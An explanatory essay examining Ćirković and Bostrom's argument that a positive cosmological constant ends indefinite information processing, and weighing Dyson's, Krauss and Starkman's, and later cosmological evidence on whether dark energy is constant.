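# Ćirković and Bostrom on the cosmological constant and the final anthropic principle

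## The final anthropic principle and the argument against it

The final anthropic principle (FAP) is the conjecture that intelligent information processing must come into existence in the universe and, once it has, will never die out. John Barrow and Frank Tipler stated it in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). They referred to information processing rather than life or mind because they took a mind to be a kind of program, which could in principle run on many sorts of hardware. The second part of the conjecture is therefore a claim about physics, since information processing can continue forever only if the universe always provides the means for it.

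Thirteen years later Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom, in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, argued that our universe will not supply them. Astronomers had just reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the most likely cause was a small positive energy in empty space. If that is the cause, they argued, no intelligent species can last forever in our universe, and its only hope would be to move to another. Ćirković was an astronomer in Belgrade and Bostrom a philosopher at the London School of Economics. They posted the paper on the arXiv preprint server on 13 June 1999, replaced it on 16 October with a version that corrected several errors, and published it in 2000 in *Astrophysics and Space Science* (volume 274, pages 675–687).

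### Expansion and the energy of empty space

Distant galaxies are moving apart, and the farther apart two of them are, the faster the distance between them grows. Cosmologists describe this as a stretching of space and track it with a scale factor, a number that doubles when the distances between far-apart galaxies double. Planets, stars and galaxies do not stretch, because gravity and other forces hold them together. For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists did not know how strongly the gravity of matter slows the expansion. A universe with enough matter, called closed, would stop expanding and collapse. A universe with less, called open, would expand forever at a slowing rate, as would a flat universe, the borderline case.

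The cosmological constant, written Λ, changes this picture because it gives empty space a small energy density that is the same everywhere and at all times. When the scale factor of the universe doubles, the density of matter falls to an eighth, but the density of vacuum energy stays the same. Any positive Λ, however small, will therefore outweigh matter in a universe that keeps expanding for long enough, and in general relativity a positive vacuum energy makes expansion accelerate. The scale factor approaches exponential growth, e^(Ht), with a constant rate H = c√(Λ/3), where c is the speed of light, so distances double in equal intervals of time. Cosmologists call this the de Sitter state, after the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter.

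Exponential expansion also isolates every observer. A galaxy recedes at a speed proportional to its distance, reaching the speed of light at the distance c/H. Light emitted from beyond this distance never reaches the observer. The distance is the observer's event horizon, and nothing that happens beyond it from now on can affect anything inside. In the de Sitter state, the horizon stays at a fixed distance while the expansion carries galaxies out through it. Eventually each observer is left with only the clump of matter that gravity holds together locally.

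The evidence that the expansion is accelerating came in 1998 from Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that reach nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness shows how far away they are. Two independent teams found that the distant ones were fainter than a slowing expansion would allow. A positive Λ making up about 70 percent of the total energy density would account for this. Some theorists had already wanted a Λ, partly because it makes a universe expanding at today's rate older. Whatever drives the acceleration is called "dark energy", and the cosmological constant is the simplest candidate.

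### Two meanings of "must"

Ćirković and Bostrom begin by separating two quite different kinds of claim that are both called "anthropic", a term the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1974. Carter's strong anthropic principle holds that the universe, including the basic constants of physics, must be of a kind that lets observers arise at some point in its history. They read this as a statement about selection, not as a law that compels the universe to produce us. Suppose a theory posits many universes, or "domains", each a separate causally connected region, and almost all of them are hostile to life. The theory still predicts that observers will find themselves in a friendly domain, because the others contain no observers. On this reading, only the existence of the many domains is speculative, and the rest is a useful truism. Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects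 and Probability* (2000), develops a theory of how to reason from evidence filtered by such selection effects.

Barrow and Tipler allowed "must" to mean much more. The interpretations they listed for their own version of the strong principle included that there is one possible universe, "designed" to generate observers, and that observers are needed to bring the universe into being. The FAP extends this line of thought. They wrote that if intelligent life had to appear for some unknown reason, but then died out at our stage, before it had any measurable effect on the universe at large, it would be hard to see why it had to appear.

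This argument is thin because it gives someone who doubts that life had to appear no reason to think that life will last. Barrow and Tipler warned that both principles were "quite speculative" and that nobody should treat either as established physics. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was harsher, writing that the final principle took them out of science and into "clouds of metaphysics and fantasy".

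But the half of the FAP that concerns the future does have physical content, and Barrow and Tipler defined it precisely. Life continues forever if information processing continues along at least one path through spacetime to the end of the universe, if the total amount processed along that path is infinite, and if the amount stored grows without limit. The storage condition matters because a machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, and in their view a civilisation that only repeats old thoughts has stopped living in any sense that matters. They also measured "forever" by the amount of thinking rather than by years, so a universe that collapses after a finite time could still qualify if the thinking in it sped up fast enough towards the end.

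### The final anthropic hypothesis

Ćirković and Bostrom drop the final anthropic principle's claim that intelligence must come into existence, to remove what they call its "teleological overtones", the suggestion that the universe has a purpose. They keep the testable half, the final anthropic hypothesis (FAH) that once intelligent information processing comes into existence, it will never die out. Intelligence has already arisen on Earth, so the hypothesis is a prediction about the future that astronomical observations can count against.

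The final anthropic principle is still ambiguous. On the individualistic reading, at least one intelligent species will exist indefinitely. On the holistic reading, every species may die out, so long as intelligent life as a whole continues. The individualistic reading implies the holistic one, but not the other way round. Ćirković and Bostrom compare the difference to two ways electric charge might be conserved, an example they take from the physicist Richard Feynman. Charge might only move from place to place, or it might vanish at one point while an equal amount appeared at another. Physics permits only the first. Nobody knows the laws that govern the rise and fall of civilisations nearly as well, so both readings remain possible.

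Ćirković and Bostrom use the individualistic reading for the rest of the paper because people might want to know whether humanity or its descendants could survive indefinitely, in the sense of performing infinitely many computations, and learning that others will still be thinking after we are gone does little to answer that question.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the case against the FAH within a single universe runs as follows.

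1. The cosmological constant is positive.
2. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant that does not recollapse first, expansion becomes exponential.
3. Under exponential expansion the usable energy within any observer's horizon runs out.
4. Information processing requires usable energy.
5. Therefore all information processing within our domain will come to an end.

The first premise is empirical, and it assumes that the energy astronomers have detected is constant and will not later decay or change sign. Given the first premise, the second follows from general relativity. Ćirković and Bostrom date the start of the exponential phase from the onset time tᵢ, when the density of vacuum energy equals that of matter.

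The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which the paper discusses only briefly. The abstract refers to a "rapid shrinking of particle horizons", which is not the best description. The particle horizon is the distance to the farthest matter whose light has had time to reach us, and that distance grows. The relevant limit is the event horizon. Its radius is fixed in the de Sitter state, according to the paper's formula, but the amount of matter inside it shrinks. This correction does not undermine the argument, because an observer with a finite and dwindling supply of matter is as badly off as one whose horizon is closing in.

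Ćirković and Bostrom also do not calculate when information processing would end. Stars and other local energy sources, such as black holes that are swallowing gas, run down at a rate that depends on how much gas each galaxy has and how it forms stars, while the expansion of the universe carries everything more distant out of reach. Ćirković and Bostrom call the balance between these two processes a "see-saw" and do not determine it. Their conclusion does not depend on the timing, because they claim only that processing stops at some time. A harder question is whether finite energy allows only finitely many computations, since the energy needed for a computation falls with the temperature of the surroundings.

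Ćirković and Bostrom also claim, though their argument from Λ does not require it, that the prospects for life are bleak in any universe that expands forever, with or without vacuum energy. They cite the 1986 book among their authorities, but Barrow and Tipler argued there that infinite processing was possible in principle in open, flat and closed universes. Barrow and Tipler did think the open case the most doubtful, and they offered a "very tentative prediction" that the universe must be flat or closed if the FAP is true.

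### What it would take to save the hypothesis

Ćirković and Bostrom conclude that the FAP in its original form, for a single universe, "can be considered refuted". They do not say the same of the FAH once it covers an ensemble of universes. There it could still be true, but only under three conditions, which the abstract lists:

- (i) chaotic inflation, or some similar model, describes reality correctly;
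- (ii) physics permits migration between causally connected domains;
- (iii) the time left before the exponential phase begins is long enough to develop the technology for such a journey.

The physicist Andrei Linde proposed the theory of chaotic inflation in 1983. Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion at the very beginning of a universe. In Linde's version, it happens in many places under different starting conditions, producing an infinite number of "mini-universes" in which life may exist. Ćirković and Bostrom mention traversable wormholes, hypothetical tunnels through spacetime, as a means of migration. They write the third condition as tᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is the time that intelligence needs to evolve and then build the means of transport. Cosmology determines tᵢ, but τ depends on biology, sociology and engineering, where little can be calculated. Their own figures place tᵢ a few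 billion years in the past, so the condition is hard to accept as written. A more natural deadline is t_h, the later time when the local supercluster of galaxies is effectively the only structure left to its inhabitants.

All three conditions are necessary, but even together they would not be enough. Travellers who reached another domain with a positive Λ would only postpone their end, so survival would take either an endless chain of migrations or a destination where life can last indefinitely. Ćirković and Bostrom say that such stringent requirements "diminish the probability" of the FAH. That seems right, but they give no numbers, and the size of the reduction depends on how likely one finds each condition.

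If new domains keep forming and some of them produce life, the holistic version of the FAH could be true without anyone travelling between domains. Each civilisation would die in its own domain while others arose elsewhere. Conditions (ii) and (iii) matter only for the individualistic version.

### What the 1986 book had already conceded

Barrow and Tipler had already drawn the paper's central inference. On page 668 of their book they noted that an ever-expanding universe with a positive cosmological constant inevitably approaches the de Sitter state, in which "information-processing dies out, event horizons exist and indefinite survival is ruled out". They had just argued that horizons prevent infinite processing because too little energy remains within reach, but they worked out the numbers only for a collapsing universe. The concession did little harm to their position in 1986, since equations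 without a cosmological constant seemed to describe the visible universe accurately, as they remarked elsewhere in the book.

Barrow and Tipler have both since referred to that passage. In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik cite the book for the claim that a positive Λ makes the extinction of information processing inevitable. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler wrote that he and Barrow had shown that intelligent life would die out if the acceleration continued forever. So the inventors of the FAP and its critics agree that if Λ is positive and stays so, life in a single universe ends.

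Ćirković and Bostrom added the news that the condition appeared to hold, which turned a remark about a hypothetical universe into an objection to the FAP in this one. A later paper, *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, places theirs beside work by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman as the start of a new phase in the subject, one that builds on advances in observational cosmology. (Physical eschatology is the study of the far future of the universe and of anything living in it.)

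Ćirković and Bostrom also added a version of the FAP for many universes. They slightly overstate the case when they say that Barrow and Tipler, in discussing the FAP, "do not refer to multiple universes in any form". The last paragraph of the 1986 book imagines life surviving in all of the many universes of quantum cosmology, and gaining control of matter in every universe that could logically exist. But those universes are parallel histories, in each of which life reaches the end by its own efforts, and the passage offers no way out of a universe that is running down. The paper of 2000 brought to the debate over the FAP the idea that a species might outlive its own universe by moving to another. Tipler, by contrast, accepts that endless acceleration would be fatal but denies that the acceleration will be endless.

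## Theory: whether endless computation is possible

Ćirković and Bostrom rely largely on earlier work to argue that a permanently positive Λ would end information processing. They use three conditions for indefinite processing that Tipler set down in 1986, which seem to rule out any universe that expands forever. They also cite Freeman Dyson's *Time Without End* (1979) among the works that find life's prospects bleak in such a universe. But Dyson concluded that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. If he was right, running out of fresh energy does not end information processing, and their argument has a gap that can be filled only by considering a temperature their paper never mentions.

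### What the event horizon does

*Cosmological horizons* (2025) puts the event horizon at 16.59 billion light years today and shows that it is still growing towards its final distance, c/H. Ćirković and Bostrom describe the horizon as shrinking, which is correct only for its comoving distance, the distance measured on a grid that expands with the universe. Galaxies sit at nearly fixed points on this grid, so the horizon moves inwards past one after another of them.

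Without Λ, none of this has to happen. Open and flat universes that contain only matter expand forever but have no event horizon, according to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*. In the open universe that Dyson studied, the number of galaxies in view grows as the square of time. Each galaxy looks smaller and smaller, but enough new ones appear to keep the sky just filled.

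### The price of a bit

A finite stock of energy limits computation only if each computation uses some minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Resetting a memory cell that might have held either 0 or 1 lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

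The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. In a universe that cools towards absolute zero, a civilisation could use less and less energy for each erasure by waiting, so infinitely many erasures could require only a finite amount of energy in total.

### Dyson's strategy

To turn this possibility into a plan, Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so that life could move into whatever body best suits the cold. He then proposed that if a creature were copied with all its internal energies reduced by some factor, and the copy were put in surroundings colder by the same factor, it would live the same life, slowed down by that factor. Quantum mechanics makes this scaling law plausible, because energy and time appear as a pair in its basic equation, but Dyson admitted that no experiment could yet test it.

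If the law holds, how much a creature experiences depends on its temperature as well as on how much time passes. A creature at half the temperature has half as many thoughts per year, and each thought takes half as much energy, so it uses a quarter of the power. The power also depends on the creature's complexity Q, the number of bits it must process in one "moment of consciousness". Dyson estimated Q at 10²³ for a human being and 10³³ for humanity as a whole.

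Cooling down is not enough, because of waste heat. Life produces heat in proportion to T², but the most heat that a radiator with a given number of electrons can emit falls as T³. Below a certain temperature, the creature cannot get rid of its heat. So Dyson has it hibernate. It is active for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator works all the time. Subjective time u and total energy use E are then

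u = f ∫ gT dt and E = kfQ ∫ gT² dt,

where f is a constant that sets the unit of subjective time at about one second of human thought. The temperature can now keep falling, provided that g falls in step with it. Let both fall as t⁻ᵖ. The first integral becomes ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, which grows without limit if p is at most 1/2. The second becomes ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt, which stays finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p in the range 1/3 < p ≤ 1/2 therefore gives infinite subjective time for a finite amount of energy.

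Dyson worked through the case p = 3/8, in which subjective time grows as the fourth root of the age of the universe, so it doubles when the universe becomes sixteen times older. By then, a society that started at 300 K and awake all the time would be running at about 106 K and awake 35 percent of the time. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules from now to eternity, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

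The plan also requires the surroundings always to be colder than the creature. In a flat universe dominated by matter, this requirement is met, because the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, falls as t^(−2/3), which is faster than the creature needs to cool.

### The temperature floor

The plan fails if Λ is positive, because the surroundings then stop cooling. In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking found that an observer surrounded by a cosmological event horizon would detect faint thermal radiation, much as an observer outside a black hole would. Its temperature, the de Sitter temperature, is ħH/2πk, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because H is constant in the de Sitter state, so is the temperature. For our universe it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

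That is very cold by present standards. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman estimated that exponential expansion stretches light from distant sources by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. At that rate, the microwave background, now at 2.7 K, will cool to the de Sitter temperature in a little over a trillion years. They posted their paper in February 1999, four months before Ćirković and Bostrom posted theirs, and used this minimum temperature to show that hibernation fails.

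The proof is short. If the temperature T never falls below some T_min, then gT² is always at least T_min times gT. Integrating both sides gives E ≥ kQT_min u, or

u ≤ E / (kQT_min).

A finite energy supply now allows only a finite amount of subjective time. This limit no longer depends on the fraction g, so no hibernation schedule can change it; hibernating only spreads the same number of thoughts over more years.

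The creature also can't use a refrigerator to cool itself below the minimum temperature. It would have to run the refrigerator forever, and Krauss and Starkman note that this would take more energy than anyone could recover from the radiation. The radiation can't power a heat engine either, because a heat engine needs a difference in temperature and everything in the region ends up equally cold.

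Krauss and Starkman's later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, reached the same conclusion without using any of Dyson's biology. They divided the most energy a civilisation could ever gather by kT ln 2, the minimum energy per bit, at the de Sitter temperature, and got a finite number of bits. Ćirković and Bostrom's argument lacks this calculation. It needs the fixed minimum energy per bit because finite energy alone does not guarantee a finite total.

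Nobody has detected the de Sitter radiation, so the support for the temperature floor is theoretical, but the theory is well established and recent work has strengthened it. In *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett*, Edward Witten (2026) describes the far future of an observer in such a universe. The region within the horizon empties of everything except the observer, whose energy settles into thermal equilibrium at the de Sitter temperature. This is a state of maximum entropy, so information processing that generates entropy cannot continue.

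Before this happens, relativity could let a user wait only a short time for a very long computation, because clocks run at different rates in different gravitational fields and the user's clock could run slowly. But Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, find that quantum effects consistently prevent such schemes from fitting infinitely many computations into a finite time. If the user and the computer can withstand energies only up to some limit, the speed-up can grow at most exponentially, at a rate set by that limit, so it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

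### Whether Λ is needed at all

Krauss and Starkman also claimed more broadly that no civilisation can last forever in any expanding universe, with or without Λ. If they are right, the discovery of dark energy changed only the details of how civilisations end.

Krauss and Starkman begin with the energy supply. Matter thins out as space expands, so a civilisation has to collect it from ever greater distances. Gravity is the best way to draw it in, but in most universes expansion eventually overcomes gravity on large scales, and everything beyond some distance is lost. The exception is a flat universe dominated by matter, where ever larger structures may keep forming, but these eventually collapse into black holes along with their inhabitants. Background radiation thins out even faster than matter. They also consider mining cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of concentrated energy left over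 from the early universe, but find that black holes would form along the strings and consume them before they could be mined.

This does little damage to Dyson's argument, which assumed a finite supply of energy from the start. A more serious problem is that a hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock to wake it. The clock uses energy and, like the civilisation itself, cannot run at arbitrarily low temperatures. It will also break one day, and if nobody is awake to repair it, the civilisation will never wake. Dyson's scheme allows short periods of hibernation, so the civilisation could inspect the clock often. But a device with any fixed chance of failing per century will fail eventually. Survival would require the chance of failure to fall so quickly that its sum over all future time stays finite, and a civilisation with a finite amount of matter can build only a limited number of backups.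 Krauss and Starkman do not calculate failure rates, so this is a strong reason for doubt but not quite a proof.

Their most general argument comes from quantum mechanics. A machine that gives off heat as it computes ends each computation in a lower energy state than it started in. To do this infinitely often, it would need an infinite sequence of states, each lower in energy than the last. But a finite system has a lowest state, with an energy gap between it and the next one up. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the machine is stuck in its lowest state and can't compute any further.

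### Reversible computing and the need to forget

The obvious way to avoid both limits is to stop giving off heat. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer erases nothing and can run every step backwards, so there is no minimum energy it must use per step, provided it stays in contact with a heat bath and runs slowly enough. Such a machine seems, at first, able to run forever at the de Sitter temperature.

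One of Krauss and Starkman's two replies is that an expanding universe cuts the machine off from its heat bath. Even over an infinite time, any finite object will absorb only finitely many more photons of the microwave background, and a machine out of equilibrium wastes heat. This argument works in a universe without Λ but is much less convincing in one with Λ, where de Sitter radiation provides a permanent heat bath.

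Their other reply holds in both cases. A civilisation with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually erase some of it to make observations or start new calculations. Erasing each bit requires kT ln 2 of energy, so the total amount of computation is again finite.

A machine that never erased anything would avoid the energy that erasure requires, but it would eventually repeat itself. With n bits of memory it has only 2ⁿ possible states, and because every step is reversible, it must return to the one it started in. Using all the matter within the horizon would only make the cycle longer. According to *What does it mean to have a quantum gravitational theory of de Sitter Space?* (2026), most researchers now accept that de Sitter space is a system of finite entropy. Witten puts that entropy at roughly 10¹²⁰ for our universe, but says nobody has a satisfactory account of the microscopic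 states underlying it.

Ćirković and Bostrom defined indefinite survival as performing infinitely many computations. Taken literally, that definition includes a perfect endless loop. Krauss and Starkman dismiss such a loop as the "eternal reshuffling of the same data", and Barrow and Tipler's requirement of unlimited storage also excludes it. Ćirković and Bostrom's refutation therefore needs an extra premise, either that the computations must differ from one another or that no real machine can loop forever without error. The second premise seems safe, because correcting an error means discarding the record of what went wrong, which is again erasure, and a machine that never corrected its errors would drift towards the equilibrium that Witten describes.

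### Dyson's black cloud

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) reported that two years of friendly argument by email had led to the surprising conclusion that both sides might be right. If life is digital, storing information in discrete states, Krauss and Starkman are right that it cannot survive forever, because the gaps between those states stay fixed while the temperature falls. If life is analog, using continuously varying quantities, he thought it could.

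Dyson's example was the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that act on one another through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools. Dyson calculated that the number of quantum states available to each grain rises as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so the cloud never gets stuck in a lowest state. Its memory also grows as it expands. In 1979 Dyson had thought it "highly unsatisfactory" to be immortal with a finite memory, and had suggested recording information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which one can measure to ever more digits as the universe expands.

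Dyson's cloud may well answer the argument about discrete energy states in a universe that cools without limit. It does not help in a universe with a positive Λ, where the temperature stops falling and the cloud cannot spread beyond the event horizon and remain a single system. The stars whose angles were to store the archives also go out of view, unless they belong to the local cluster. Krauss and Starkman's broad claim therefore remains in dispute, but Dyson's reply does not refute their narrower claim about Λ.

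### Dark energy that weakens

The case against endless computation is strong if Λ is constant, but it depends heavily on that assumption. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney tested Dyson's plan with other kinds of dark energy. Physicists describe these by the equation of state w, the ratio of pressure to energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 exactly, and expansion accelerates for any w below −1/3. If w is constant and greater than −1, the expansion rate H falls as 1/t. The horizon temperature falls at the same rate, which is faster than the t⁻ᵖ the plan requires. So the plan works for every constant w between −1 and −1/3, but fails at w = −1.

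Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, finds the same pattern in the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which falls as 1/t when w is above −1 and stays constant when w equals −1. This is more a consistency check than independent support, since Vakili also assumes that the relevant temperature of the surroundings is that of the horizon.

Even if dark energy weakens, endless computation may not be possible. Freese and Kinney also considered quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy changes slowly over time. For a field φ with potential energy proportional to φⁿ, they found that endless computation requires n to be less than −2. Otherwise the horizon's temperature falls more slowly than t^(−1/3), and the computation would need infinite energy.

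Freese and Kinney also answered the argument about the lowest state. A quantum wave longer than the horizon cannot behave as an ordinary quantum state, so the size of the horizon sets the lowest energy available. In de Sitter space this size is fixed, and they agreed that Krauss and Starkman are right in that case. If the horizon keeps growing, lower and lower states become available, and the machine never reaches a lowest one. They called this argument "obviously speculative" and were unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. They did not address the alarm clock problem.

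They also conceded that as long as expansion accelerates, matter outside the local region stays out of reach, so memory remains finite even if the number of computations is infinite. In their words, "any individual is doomed to mortality". Life in their universe could think forever, but it would have to keep forgetting, and it would fail Barrow and Tipler's requirement that storage grow without limit. The FAH in Ćirković and Bostrom's sense could therefore be true there while the FAP in its original sense was false. Whether w is −1 thus matters a great deal to the FAH but hardly at all to the FAP.

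Barrow and Hervik looked for an energy supply that never runs out. They considered open universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling in one direction then stretches more than light travelling in another, which creates temperature differences that a machine can exploit. Gravitational waves sustain the unevenness, which can be arbitrarily small, and the total information processed grows without limit, even if the machine's efficiency slowly falls towards zero. This result challenges Krauss and Starkman's claim that recoverable energy is finite in every universe, though not decisively, because Barrow and Hervik count the entropy produced in a region that expands with the universe, and a civilisation would have to keep harvesting energy across that growing region.

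The result holds only if space is infinite and Λ is not positive, because a positive Λ smooths out the unevenness exponentially fast. Barrow and Hervik expected it to fail under stable quintessence too, since any lasting acceleration shuts off the supply of tidal energy they wanted to tap. This does not contradict Freese and Kinney, whose civilisation runs on stored energy and needs only a universe that keeps getting colder.

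## Measurement: how much time, space and energy the universe allows

When Ćirković and Bostrom wrote, the Hubble constant H₀, the universe's current expansion rate, was so uncertain that they allowed for any value from 50 to 80 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years). Astronomers now know it to within about ten percent. With better figures, we can recalculate the paper's dates, check its premise that Λ is positive and constant, and estimate how much time, space and energy such a Λ would leave for anyone living in the universe.

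### When vacuum energy overtook matter

For a flat universe, Ćirković and Bostrom give the onset time as

tᵢ = t₀ + τₘ [sinh⁻¹(1) − sinh⁻¹(√x)] / √x.

Here t₀ is the present age of the universe, x is the ratio of vacuum energy density to matter density today, and sinh⁻¹ is the inverse hyperbolic sine. The time constant τₘ equals 2/(3H₀√Ωₘ), where Ωₘ is matter's share of the total energy density. If x is 1, the bracket is zero and the onset is now, while a larger x puts the onset in the past.

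With H₀ = 67.4 and Ωₘ = 0.315, which fit the Planck satellite's map of the microwave background, τₘ is 17.2 billion years, x is 2.17 and √x is 1.475. The bracket is 0.881 − 1.181, or about −0.30, so the onset was 3.5 billion years ago, when the universe was 10.3 billion years old. Measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae give an H₀ closer to 73, which would move the date to about 3.2 billion years ago.

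The paper puts the change 2 to 4 billion years ago. This looks like a mistake, because its own formula gives 3.2 to 5.1 billion years for the Hubble constants it considers. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since all these dates are in the past.

The onset time is a convenient marker for a gradual change. Expansion had already begun to accelerate about 6 billion years ago, when vacuum energy was only half as dense as matter, because vacuum energy's negative pressure doubles its effect on the expansion. The expansion is not yet fully exponential. Its rate will fall from 67.4 to about 56 km/s/Mpc and level off there. Distances will then double every 12 billion years, and the event horizon will settle at 17.5 billion light years.

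### Is Λ positive?

The evidence for dark energy now includes the microwave background and the clustering of galaxies as well as the supernovae of 1998. In *Still Accelerating*, Wiseman, Popovic and colleagues (2026) describe the case as strong even without supernovae, though they were answering a serious challenge to the supernova evidence.

*Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025) argues that supernovae from younger stars are fainter, even after the usual corrections to their brightness. Distant supernovae come from a time when stars were younger, so they would look too faint, and astronomers would mistake this for acceleration. After correcting for age, the paper finds that the universe's expansion is no longer speeding up.

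Wiseman and colleagues reply that the analysis left out a standard correction for the mass of the host galaxy, which correlates with age. When they applied it to the same supernovae, the trend with age shrank to less than a quarter of the claimed size and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The challengers had already argued that a mass correction can't remove an age effect, because the average mass of host galaxies changes little over cosmic time while their age changes a great deal.

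A second test is harder to rebut because it barely depends on the mass correction. Nearby galaxies of different shapes differ in average age by several billion years, and the proposed effect should make supernovae in the older galaxies 0.09 to 0.18 magnitudes brighter. The measured difference is 0.037 ± 0.020 magnitudes. Wiseman and colleagues also argue that the challengers overstated the change in age between near and distant supernovae by a factor of three to five, partly because they treated a galaxy's age as the age of the star that exploded in it.

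In *Still non-accelerating* (2026), the challengers continue to defend the age correction, citing detections of the effect at high significance in two samples. On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case. But the challengers' model still includes dark energy, of a kind that changes quickly, so their claim bears more on whether dark energy is constant than on whether it exists.

### Is it constant?

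The evidence for a cosmological constant, Λ, has become weaker. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million light years apart than at other separations, after adjusting for expansion. Cosmologists call this pattern baryon acoustic oscillations and use it as a ruler. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures how large the ruler appears at different distances, which shows how fast the universe expanded at different times. Cosmologists get the ruler's true length from the cosmic microwave background and use supernovae to measure more recent expansion.

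To look for change, researchers let the equation of state vary with the scale factor a, which is 1 today:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Physicists express how much better the data fit other values as a number of standard deviations, σ. If Λ were constant and the measurement errors were estimated correctly, a 3σ result would turn up by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

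*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) collects the figures for DESI's first data release, for its second release in 2025, and for the second release after astronomers recalibrated the supernova data. CMB stands for the cosmic microwave background, and the other names are supernova catalogues.

| Data | First release | Second release | Supernovae recalibrated |
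|---|---|---|---|
| DESI + CMB | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| DESI + CMB + Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| DESI + CMB + Union | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.3σ |
| DESI + CMB + Dark Energy Survey | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.3σ |

The much-discussed 4.2σ result has gone, and the catalogues now consistently give a hint of a little over 3σ. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that recalibrating the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae moved the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but moved the combined result by about 1σ. The signal depends on how several data sets fit together, so a small shift in one can change it considerably.

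Later work in 2026 still hints that dark energy is not constant, but the evidence falls short of a discovery. Camilleri and colleagues merged two catalogues into a sample of 2,884 likely supernovae and, with the other data, found w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, which is 3.3σ from a constant. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) sorted DESI's galaxies in two new ways and got 3.4σ and 3.3σ, compared with 3.2σ for the standard analysis. But *SPT-3G D1* (2026), using new data from the South Pole Telescope, reports less than 3σ for two of three supernova catalogues.

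The broadest check comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which also measured how the gravity of matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. Using that survey alone, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found a 2.2σ departure from a cosmological constant. Adding data from DESI and the microwave background raised it to 3.0σ. When they left out each kind of data in turn, the result stayed between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. It was 2.6σ without supernovae, so errors in the supernova data can't fully explain the departure.

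Most of these results reuse the same DESI distances and much the same microwave background data, so they are not all independent confirmations. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, add that the signal currently comes mainly from distances. Changing dark energy should also affect how fast galaxies and clusters grow, and evidence of that effect would be much more persuasive.

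Another reason for caution is that, assuming dark energy is constant, DESI and the microwave background disagree somewhat about how much matter the universe contains. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) puts the overall disagreement at 2.3σ and accepts that this is part of the reason more flexible models may fit better. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) argues that the DESI signal is this disagreement about matter "repackaged", and that the part of the data that would reveal changing dark energy is consistent with a constant. If so, one of the measurements may be wrong.

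Camilleri and colleagues also found that a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for having extra adjustable parameters, only weakly favours dark energy that changes over time. In the best fit, w was below −1 in the past and is above −1 now. Abbott and colleagues note that the usual models with a single field cannot produce this change. Either the physics is more complicated than most theorists had hoped or something is slightly wrong with the data.

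A constant Λ is still a reasonable working assumption, but it is less secure than it seemed ten years ago.

### Why past expansion cannot settle the future

The formula for w that Camilleri and colleagues use is a straight line fitted to the past, and there is no reason to trust it outside the range of the data. Extended into the future, it makes w rise without limit, which nobody believes. If their best fit were exactly right and continued to hold, acceleration would stop by the time distances had grown to about 1.8 times their present size. Dark energy would then fade away, matter would dominate again, and there would be no permanent event horizon, which would completely undo the argument of Ćirković and Bostrom.

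The same problem would arise if every measurement gave w = −1. *Dark Energy and the Accelerating Universe* (2008) illustrates it with an imaginary universe that appears to contain only matter. A vacuum energy one billionth as dense as the matter would be undetectable, yet it would dominate once distances had grown a thousandfold. Expansion would then become exponential if the vacuum energy were positive, and the universe would collapse if it were negative. More precise measurements would only show that any such change must come later.

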